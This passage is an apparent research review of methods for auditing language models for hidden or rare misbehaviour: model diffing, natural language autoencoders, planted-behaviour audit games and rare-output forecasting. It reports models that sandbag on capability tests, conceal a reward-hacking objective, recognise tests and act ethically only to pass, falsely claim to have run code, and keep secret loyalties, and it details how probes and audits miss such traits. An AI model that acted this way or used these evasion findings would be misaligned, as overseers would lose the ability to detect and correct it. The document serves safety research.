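Here x and x′ are the activations of the base and finetuned models, and only the unshared latents, which the researchers set at 80% of the total, may contribute to the second bracket. The researchers also collect each model's answers to 100,000 random prompts and run both models on all the answers, which emphasizes whatever finetuning changed.

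This method found latents that controlled the planted behaviour in all ten models tested, while the version with permanently shared latents succeeded on six. The method found no new latents when applied to two identical copies of a model, so it doesn't seem to produce false differences. But all ten models had been narrowly finetuned, which often leaves traces even on unrelated text. If one random prompt in a million triggered the behaviour, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing no trigger.

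It is also unclear how much the dictionary adds. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model asked to compare the two models' behaviour did about as well as a dictionary method and usually described the differences more abstractly.

Other methods amplify the difference between the two models instead of describing it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes doing this to their next-token predictions. Suppose finetuning raises the probability of a harmful next word from one in a million to one in 10,000. Applying the same hundredfold change again would raise it to about one in 100, which an auditor could find by sampling a few hundred responses. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* also targets behaviours that standard evaluations seldom catch. Amplification makes a rare response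 to a given prompt more common, but if only an unusual prompt triggers the behaviour, the auditor still has to find that prompt.

An auditor can compare models without suspecting a particular fault, but still has to suspect the right stage of training, because a fault already in the earlier model won't show up as a difference.

### Putting activations into words

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic's investigators used on the cybersecurity incidents, describes activations in text instead of using a list of latents. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone.

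Copies of the target don't know how to do this at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with ordinary finetuning. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets, guessing what a model reading each snippet would be keeping track of. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the pair recovers about 30% to 40% of the variance. Joint training then repeats four steps:

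1. Take an activation vector h from the target model, scaled to length 1.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description z into a vector R(z), and calculate the error ‖h − R(z)‖².
4. Make the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions with the smallest errors, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce the errors further.

The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance.

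This design doesn't need a separate latent for each concept because words can be combined. A verbaliser can write "a small coffee shop in the Mission District" even if that café never came up in its training, provided it can read the concept from the activation. But each description covers the activation at a single token, so the method still needs a prompt that puts the model in the rare context.

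### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the NLA descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it replied. Across five such transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later switched to and hardly ever other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. It is hard to see what probe could have led them to this explanation before anyone had thought of it.

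Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. These signs appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding. The rate was under 1% in real conversations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and pushing the model's activations towards "this is a test" raised it. These results support the method, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the percentages can only be used to compare conditions.

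These rates come from descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript, which can miss brief signals. If a suspicion appeared in the activations for 20 of a response's 4,000 tokens, a sample of 50 would include at least one of those tokens only about 22% of the time. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words did.

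### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model from the earlier audits. It was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

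Neither the NLA nor the dictionary in this experiment was trained on the invented documents. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The dictionary had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. NLA descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even on general prompts. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target model, so it already had some knowledge of the documents.

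This is a clear improvement, but most audits still failed. In a typical success, the agent first got the model to behave oddly and then used the NLA to find out why. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. Recipes are an ordinary subject, so the agents could easily come across the chocolate. A behaviour with a rare trigger would be much harder to bring out.

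The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint detected the concept of reward-model bias, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases.

### When the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt about a rhyme that did not contain them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specifics, and that true claims were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check claims about the prompt against its text, but has no such check for claims about the model's reasoning.

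Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. If the verbaliser always wrote "cat" for activations about dogs and "dog" for those about cats, the reconstructor could learn the swap and still reconstruct the activations without error.

Different training may help. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) score a description by the whole range of activations that would fit it, rather than by a single reconstruction. This limited the growth of invented claims during training in three families of open models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage that rewards true claims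 about the text, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that some of their scores peaked early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. The verbaliser has limited space, so it may drop information that would help an auditor in favour of details that help the reconstructor.

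Describing every token also takes too much computation to be practical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. This worked well for signals that lasted, such as a model inventing a result over several sentences. But a signal at one token makes up only 1/256 of the average over 256 tokens, and the NLA recovered a secret word less often as the window grew. Averaging may therefore miss the brief signals that an auditor of rare behaviour needs.

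An auditor using an NLA doesn't have to guess the fault, but does have to choose which transcripts and tokens to read. Activations from ordinary conversations may not show what the model would do in a rare situation. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. None of their improvements to the NLA raised its score on this test, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about how the model would behave under other conditions.

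## What audits of models with planted behaviours found

To test auditing methods, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. Whether the results apply to rare misbehaviour depends largely on how often the planted behaviour was active in the text the auditors examined.

### A hidden objective that often showed

The best-known of these experiments is described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, from March 2025. Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models, which was also used in the later test of natural language autoencoders. The model first learned about these biases from invented documents. Reinforcement learning and finetuning on sample responses then taught it to exploit them, and further training taught it to conceal the objective when questioned.

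Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries as one of several techniques used in that audit and reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents.

The dictionary had two advantages: its training text included the invented documents, and the behaviour was common. The biases concerned ordinary things such as recipes, decimal places and film recommendations, so almost any varied set of conversations would contain examples.

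Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and used a dictionary that had not been trained on the documents. They summed each latent's activation on the token that opens the assistant's turn, across all the prompts used to teach the model to exploit the biases, and inspected the top 20 latents. One fired wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance when it added needless decimal places or urged the user to vote. It also fired on the invented documents.

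In the original Llama, the same latent fires mainly on chemistry and other technical text. An explainer given only ordinary text would have labelled it "technical content", and an auditor would probably have ignored it. This fits the evidence that finetuning reuses existing parts of a model. But the prompts came from data chosen to bring out the biases, and the researchers already knew the objective. They are unsure whether finding this latent would have helped a blind team.

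*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that also took on the original challenge and uncovered the hidden goal, using tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability. In one example, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. This was easy to check because drinks come up in many conversations. If the behaviour had a rare trigger, an agent could form the right hypothesis and still fail to confirm it.

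### Models that underperformed on purpose

Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for example by doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) divided researchers into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the ones that did.

Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. One, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks unless its prompt began with a secret string of tokens. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and indenting its tool descriptions by two spaces instead of the usual four restored its ability. Both models sandbagged throughout the relevant tests unless the rare trigger was present.

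Even so, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Rarity can't explain this failure, since the behaviour appeared throughout the transcripts. Cedar's deliberate mistakes looked like those a weaker model would make unintentionally.

Internal tools did somewhat better. Deception probes gave Cedar raised scores on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The red team had trained Oak and one of the harmless models to overuse double negatives, expecting this to confuse the probes, and it did.

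The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Finetuning Cedar on a single correct solution restored its full performance, and the team identified Cedar as a sandbagger. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. A later experiment showed that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 percentage points. The method also raised a harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

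The blue team did not use dictionaries during the game. Afterwards, when everyone knew which models were which, the researchers applied a public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak. The most active latents on the tests included some whose descriptions mentioned programming errors, hedging or refusal. When Cedar was sandbagging, a latent described as the assistant acknowledging potentially incorrect information was also more active on tests than in ordinary chat. But it was not among the most active latents, and its strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging.

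The original Llama produced a similar warning sign for no sinister reason. The description of its most active latent on the tests was about refusing an unethical request, although the tests contained no explicit refusals. Taylor and colleagues note that a blue team could have mistaken this for evidence of sandbagging. They still disagree about whether dictionaries would have helped.

### A benchmark with 14 behaviours

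A single planted behaviour can make a tool look unusually good or bad, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 behaviours. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

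The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them captured the behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
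| Writing the user's messages in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Continuing many varied answers that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only converse with the target model, and a second language model writes their varied prompts. Simpler versions without the second model did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed the target's internals helped most on the easiest models, which had learned their planted behaviours from documents and had weaker training against confession. On those models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The dictionary gave little benefit on any type of model.

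There were exceptions. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the dictionary, whose latents pointed it towards AI policy. With two of the conversational tools, it succeeded in 15. On models that cheated at programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers, the dictionary gave informative descriptions of latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent failed to use them and asked generic questions about coding.

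The planted behaviours varied widely in how often they appeared. One model flattered users all the time, while another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The dictionary tool used the same 50 generic prompts for every model. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 100, 50 random prompts have only a 39% chance of including it, and the chance falls to 5% if the trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000.

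None of the internal tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. A tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated users from different companies. Getting a model to supply its own trigger in this way may be the most useful thing a tool can do when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. This worked on models with the weaker training against confession, but in the replication of the 2025 audit, the same technique revealed almost nothing once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

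### When the auditor does not know the trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes the hardest case for an auditor, in which a behaviour does not appear on ordinary inputs, its trigger is unknown, and there may be no trusted earlier version of the model to compare it with.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied models that encouraged extreme harmful acts in favour of one politician, but rarely did so unless the user had shown extreme views of a certain kind. The main models did this in about 70% of conversations where both the user's views and the politician matched, and in at most 2.5% where either didn't.

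The researchers tried five conversational techniques, with 30 responses per technique at each level of auditor knowledge. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, or when they knew what kind of user activated the behaviour but not which politician it favoured. When they knew the politician, between 0% and 17% of responses from the main models revealed the loyalty, depending on the technique and the model. An automated auditor also failed to bring out the behaviour when it was not given the politician's name.

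This behaviour needs two conditions at once, so knowing one of them may not be enough. We can't tell from the experiment whether dictionaries or probes would have done better, because Lamerton and Roger tested no tools that read a model's internals. They found that a language model could pick out the harmful examples in the training data, but an outside auditor may not have that data.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the trigger. The auditor names a suspected behaviour and collects a few hundred blatant examples of it that contain no trigger. The auditor then finetunes the model on them, changing only a small, random share of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it everywhere with fewer changes than one learning it from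 scratch.

To compare behaviours that are easier or harder to learn, they calculate:

recovered share = behaviour score after training a fraction of the parameters ÷ behaviour score after training all of them

The first tests covered five models that misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten conversational attacks could not distinguish these models from harmless controls. Training 5% of the parameters did distinguish them, although it worked poorly when the planted behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from an untrained model, even with examples that were only related to the planted behaviour.

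The most relevant result for natural misbehaviour comes from the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, a behaviour nobody planted. The researchers' own test prompts did not reveal it, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search for prompts. After training 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for false claims about running code, but 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

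This is good evidence that an audit can detect a behaviour that does not appear on the auditor's own prompts. But false claims about code may also be easier to learn with few parameters because they resemble the model's ordinary answers, and dividing by the score after full training may not fully correct for this. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Like a probe, the method requires the auditor to name the behaviour first.

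### Are these tests too easy?

Planted behaviours may be unusually visible inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that the traces of narrow finetuning completely overpower those of ordinary chat training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* finds that planting a behaviour changes the model's weights mostly along one direction. This concentration may also help tools that compare neurons before and after finetuning. A natural fault, learned from examples scattered through varied training data, would probably be harder to isolate.

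The amount of training is also unrealistic. In *AuditBench*, each model learned its behaviour from 3,000 demonstrations or 40,000 documents. A fault that a model picks up by accident could come from far fewer examples.

To test the realism objection, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when given the trigger. They then used four internal tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activation vectors.

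The training method made a large difference to how often activation oracles revealed the quirk. They revealed it 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models that had learned it from another model's responses, and 10.8% when it was built into a normal stage of chat training. The researchers found little valid signal from dictionaries and left them out of the main results.

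Mixing in unrelated training data, a common suggestion for making the tests more realistic, had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy in four. Earlier work had found that mixing reliably made planted behaviours harder to find. The models or training methods may explain the difference, but mixing alone does not guarantee a harder test.

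Some tests may also be too hard. The *AuditBench* models were specifically trained not to confess, and the sandbagging red team tried to defeat the auditors. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained their models to underperform automatically. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might have to work out when and how to do it, and an auditor could read that reasoning. Natural misbehaviour may also appear in milder forms elsewhere, as it did before the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

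These arguments may balance out for a model's general tendency to hide things, but they do little to answer the objection about frequency. A model trained to deny that it flatters people still flatters them in front of the auditor, whereas the auditor may never see a rare behaviour.

Researchers seldom measure how often the trigger for a planted behaviour appears in ordinary use. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares earlier studies on five measures, including how often a model shows the planted behaviour and how natural its activations are, but none of the five covers how often the trigger appears. According to the paper, the 2025 hidden-objective audit reported only how often the model showed the planted behaviour.

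### Varying how often the trigger appears

A fair test of rare behaviour would vary the frequency of the trigger and keep everything else the same. Researchers could use company names as triggers, ranging from a name that appears in 1% of conversations to one that appears in one in a million. They would train each model on the same number of examples and check that each shows the behaviour equally often when the trigger is present. They would need several names at each frequency, in case some are easier to find for other reasons.

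The models would also have to stay quiet without the trigger. If q is the share of conversations that contain the trigger, r the chance of the behaviour when it is present, and l the chance when it is absent, then an auditor who reads n random conversations sees the behaviour at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s = qr + (1 − q)l

Szablewski and colleagues found that their directly trained models showed the quirk in 0.14% of responses to unrelated prompts, on average. The table shows what a leak of that size would do if r is 70% and the auditor reads 1,000 conversations:

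| Trigger appears in | Chance of seeing the behaviour, no leak | With a 0.14% leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation in 100 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 88% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 77% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.7% | 76% |

With the leak, cutting the trigger's frequency from one conversation in 1,000 to one in 100,000 barely changes how often the behaviour appears, because the auditor would mostly see it in conversations without the trigger. A test could therefore appear to show that auditors can find very rare behaviours when the planted behaviour was more common than the trigger.

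Auditors would then examine these models mixed with harmless ones, without knowing which were which, and spend the same amount of time and computation on each. The researchers would plot the auditors' success against the trigger's frequency, with a separate curve for each tool and for false alarms on the harmless models. They should score auditors separately on naming the behaviour and naming the trigger.

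None of these audit experiments includes such a test. Szablewski and colleagues suggest training models to show a quirk at several rates, but they mean how often it appears when the trigger is present, which is r in the formula. *AuditBench* has both common and rare behaviours, but they differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of frequency.

The shape of the curves would show what each tool contributes. If success with a dictionary fell at the same frequency as success with chat alone, the dictionary would mainly help auditors understand behaviour they could already bring out. If success with the dictionary stayed high after chat had failed, the dictionary would detect something present in the model even without the trigger. Limited-parameter finetuning should in principle give a nearly flat curve, since its examples don't include the trigger, but only for behaviours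 the auditor thinks to test.

A second set of models should also vary the number of training examples. In natural training data, a behaviour with a rare trigger would usually have few examples, so it might leave much weaker traces than one planted with thousands.

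## What an auditor may conclude from finding nothing

In the experiments with planted behaviours, the researchers knew what the auditors had missed. An auditor who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether the model is fine or has a fault that the search missed. The more likely the search was to find a fault if there was one, the more reassuring a clean result is.

### Four steps that all have to work

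*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of explaining a network into three stages: breaking it into parts, describing the parts and testing the descriptions. Each stage can fail. An auditor who uses a dictionary to look for misbehaviour in a rare context depends on similar stages, but first the context has to occur in the text.

Suppose the context occurs once in a million prompts and the auditor runs 100,000. In this example only the first probability is calculated. The other three are guesses for illustration, and each is the chance that a step works if the earlier ones did:

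| Step | Chance of success | Chance that all steps so far worked |
|---|---|---|
| The context occurs in the sample | 9.5% (calculated) | 9.5% |
| A latent represents it | 60% (assumed) | 5.7% |
| The latent's description is right | 70% (assumed) | 4.0% |
| The auditor notices it | 50% (assumed) | 2.0% |

Let s be the chance that the search finds an existing fault, here 2%, and let π be the chance of a fault as the auditor saw it beforehand. If faultless models always pass, then:

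chance of a fault after a clean result = π(1 − s) ÷ [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

An auditor who started at 10% should end at 9.8%. The audit has provided almost no evidence.

The example also suggests that running more prompts would help most. Running three million prompts instead of 100,000 would raise the total from 2% to 20%, even with the dictionary and descriptions unchanged. Raising each of the three assumed figures to 90% would raise it only to about 7%. Better descriptions would help little until the auditor's text includes the context.

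The assumed figures may also be too optimistic, since the dictionary and the explainer probably had few examples of the context too. But harmful output may be obvious to an auditor without any latent, and some methods, such as finetuning a small share of a model's parameters, don't require the context to occur.

### What an empty sample rules out

If a behaviour occurs on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no case in n random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For one in a million and 100,000 prompts this is 90.5%, which gives the 9.5% in the table. We can also turn the question round and ask how large p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of an empty sample:

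(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an auditor tests 100,000 prompts and finds no cases, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3 in 100,000. Over a billion prompts, that rate would produce 30,000 cases. The true number could also be zero, and the auditor can't tell which from this sample. To bring the bound down to three cases in a billion, the auditor would need to test a billion prompts and find none. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions of queries a day.

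The bound covers only behaviour that the auditor would recognise. If the auditor overlooks half of the cases at random, the bound doubles, but running more prompts can bring it back down. More prompts don't help if the auditor's method can't detect the behaviour at all. Suppose the auditor relies on the dictionary alone, and there is a 40% chance that the dictionary has no latent for the context. A faulty model would then pass at least 40% of the time, however many prompts the auditor ran, so no sample size would justify 95% confidence.

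The prompts must also resemble real use, and the model must treat them as real. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a case where the model did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. It had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Testing with more prompts of the same kind would have made the misleading 0% look more precise without correcting it.

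### Forecasting from near misses

An auditor can learn more from each prompt by measuring how close it came to causing harm. A prompt that got a harmless answer may still have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that its highest values tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n:

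−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−c)

They estimate the constants C and c from the ten highest values in the test set and use the formula to forecast larger numbers of prompts. Each tenfold increase in n shrinks −log p by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is two-thirds:

| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
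| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The main experiments used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

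The same measurements can reveal a risk that no single prompt would show. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

These are good results for a method that takes so little compute, but most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They also depended on test prompts and real prompts coming from the same distribution.

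Sampling from the right distribution isn't quite enough for a rare context, because a small sample may still contain no example of the kind of prompt that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) show that the forecast can then be far too low, since the formula describes only the other prompts. They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the risk was that a response would begin with an offensive word. It was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

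*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more reliable forecasts, but from an easier test. The researchers wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and used 30% of these prompts to forecast risk on the other 70%. If they split the prompts at random, nearly every query had paraphrases in both groups, so the test seldom included an unfamiliar kind of request.

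This kind of forecasting therefore suits dangers that build up gradually, such as increasingly effective ways of wording a forbidden request, but it works poorly for hidden triggers. If a model writes faulty code only for one company, prompts about other companies may show no raised risk, leaving nothing to extrapolate from. Schwarzer and Niekum point out more generally that no forecaster can predict risk on rare inputs if the common inputs carry little information about it.

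One proposal is to finetune the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. The idea is promising for developers, but it probably helps only with the kinds of rare input that appear in the finetuning data.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

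In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model's top prediction would be one particular token, given a fully specified distribution of inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would almost always have found nothing. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times per distribution.

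One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution q in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change:

probability = average over inputs from q of [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × (1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0)

Here p(x) is the input's original probability. Suppose a word that triggers the output appears in one in a million inputs under the original distribution and one in ten under the altered one. About a tenth of the samples will then produce the output. Each of these samples is given a weight of 1/100,000, so the average is one in a million, which matches the original rate.

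The other approach can estimate the probability without finding a triggering input. It splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share that would produce the token.

Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the behaviour, and an auditor facing an unknown trigger can't find them. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, yet the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. This is a good reason to keep working on estimates from activations, but the evidence so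 far comes from models with one to four layers, inputs made of independently chosen tokens, and outputs one token long.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) continued this work on small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, and that the pairing method tends to overestimate because uncorrelated parts needn't be independent. Their own method reaches a rare event in stages by keeping the activations closest to producing the output, generating new ones like them, and repeating. If each stage keeps the top tenth, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million (0.1⁶).

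The paper's method did better overall when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the pairing method could do better when underestimates were much worse. An auditor of catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer the estimate that errs on the high side.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a similar staged search that needs only a model's responses. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's token vectors. The researchers say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

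Staged methods also need behavior that can appear in degrees. A search for overly long answers can build on ones that are slightly too long, but a backdoor that does nothing until the exact trigger appears may provide no partial results to guide the search.

### How much the named latents cover

Estimates like these leave open how much of a model's activity an auditor has actually understood. One way to measure this is to rebuild the activations using only the latents that someone has interpreted:

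share covered = 1 − (total squared error of the rebuilt vectors ÷ total squared distance of the true vectors from their mean)

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on a task where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Fifteen latents responded selectively to particular names. They accounted for 31% of the variance, compared with 99.7% for the whole dictionary. These latents seemed to explain this simple ability, but when Munigety switched off all fifteen, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts.

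The 99.7% is unusually high, probably because the dictionary was trained on activations from this one narrow task. Variance is an imperfect measure of what matters. In the models where Delisle and Tan found one dominant direction, an auditor could report 90% coverage after explaining very little. Coverage can also be high when the rarest features are missing, because those features barely affect the variance.

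The summary of Wiblin's 2025 podcast interview with Neel Nanda suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be useful if other techniques fill the gaps. This seems right for monitoring behaviour that recurs, but such coverage would give much less protection if the missing tenth were mainly concepts from rare contexts.

### Complete description or targeted tools

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Researchers disagree about how much of their effort should go to predicting behaviour.

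Nanda and colleagues say their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They consider near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, and see no sign that dictionaries' reconstruction error will go away. They still value dictionaries for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommend trying simple methods first and judging all methods by their results on practical tasks, including audits of planted behaviours. One of their main examples is Sonnet 4.5, where the researchers used a single direction to correct a misleading test, despite having a very incomplete understanding of the model.

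Nanda and colleagues call complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and don't argue that everyone should stop working on it. A commenter on the post objected that choosing work for its expected payoff steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true and report some disagreement within their own team.

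Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that a clean transcript of a model's reasoning may be weaker evidence than it used to be, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

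There is a strong case for using targeted tools to find faults, because one confirmed example proves that a fault exists, even if the auditor understands little about the rest of the model. Showing that a model has no faults is much harder, because it would require something closer to a complete description of the model, which neither team expects to have soon. If a targeted tool finds nothing, that is evidence only against the faults it could have detected, so auditors will have to limit their claims to those faults.

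### What an audit report could state

A narrower claim is useful only if readers can see its limits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating explanations as statistical estimates, stating their uncertainty and testing them against specific alternatives. Munigety also recommends borrowing two practices from other sciences, deciding in advance what would count as a detection and measuring how often a monitor misses cases or raises false alarms.

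For an audit that relies on a dictionary, the report could include entries like these, all of which are invented:

| Item | Example entry | What readers can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Text sampled | 100,000 prompts, drawn at random from one month of use | the upper bound of 3 in 100,000, and whose use it covers |
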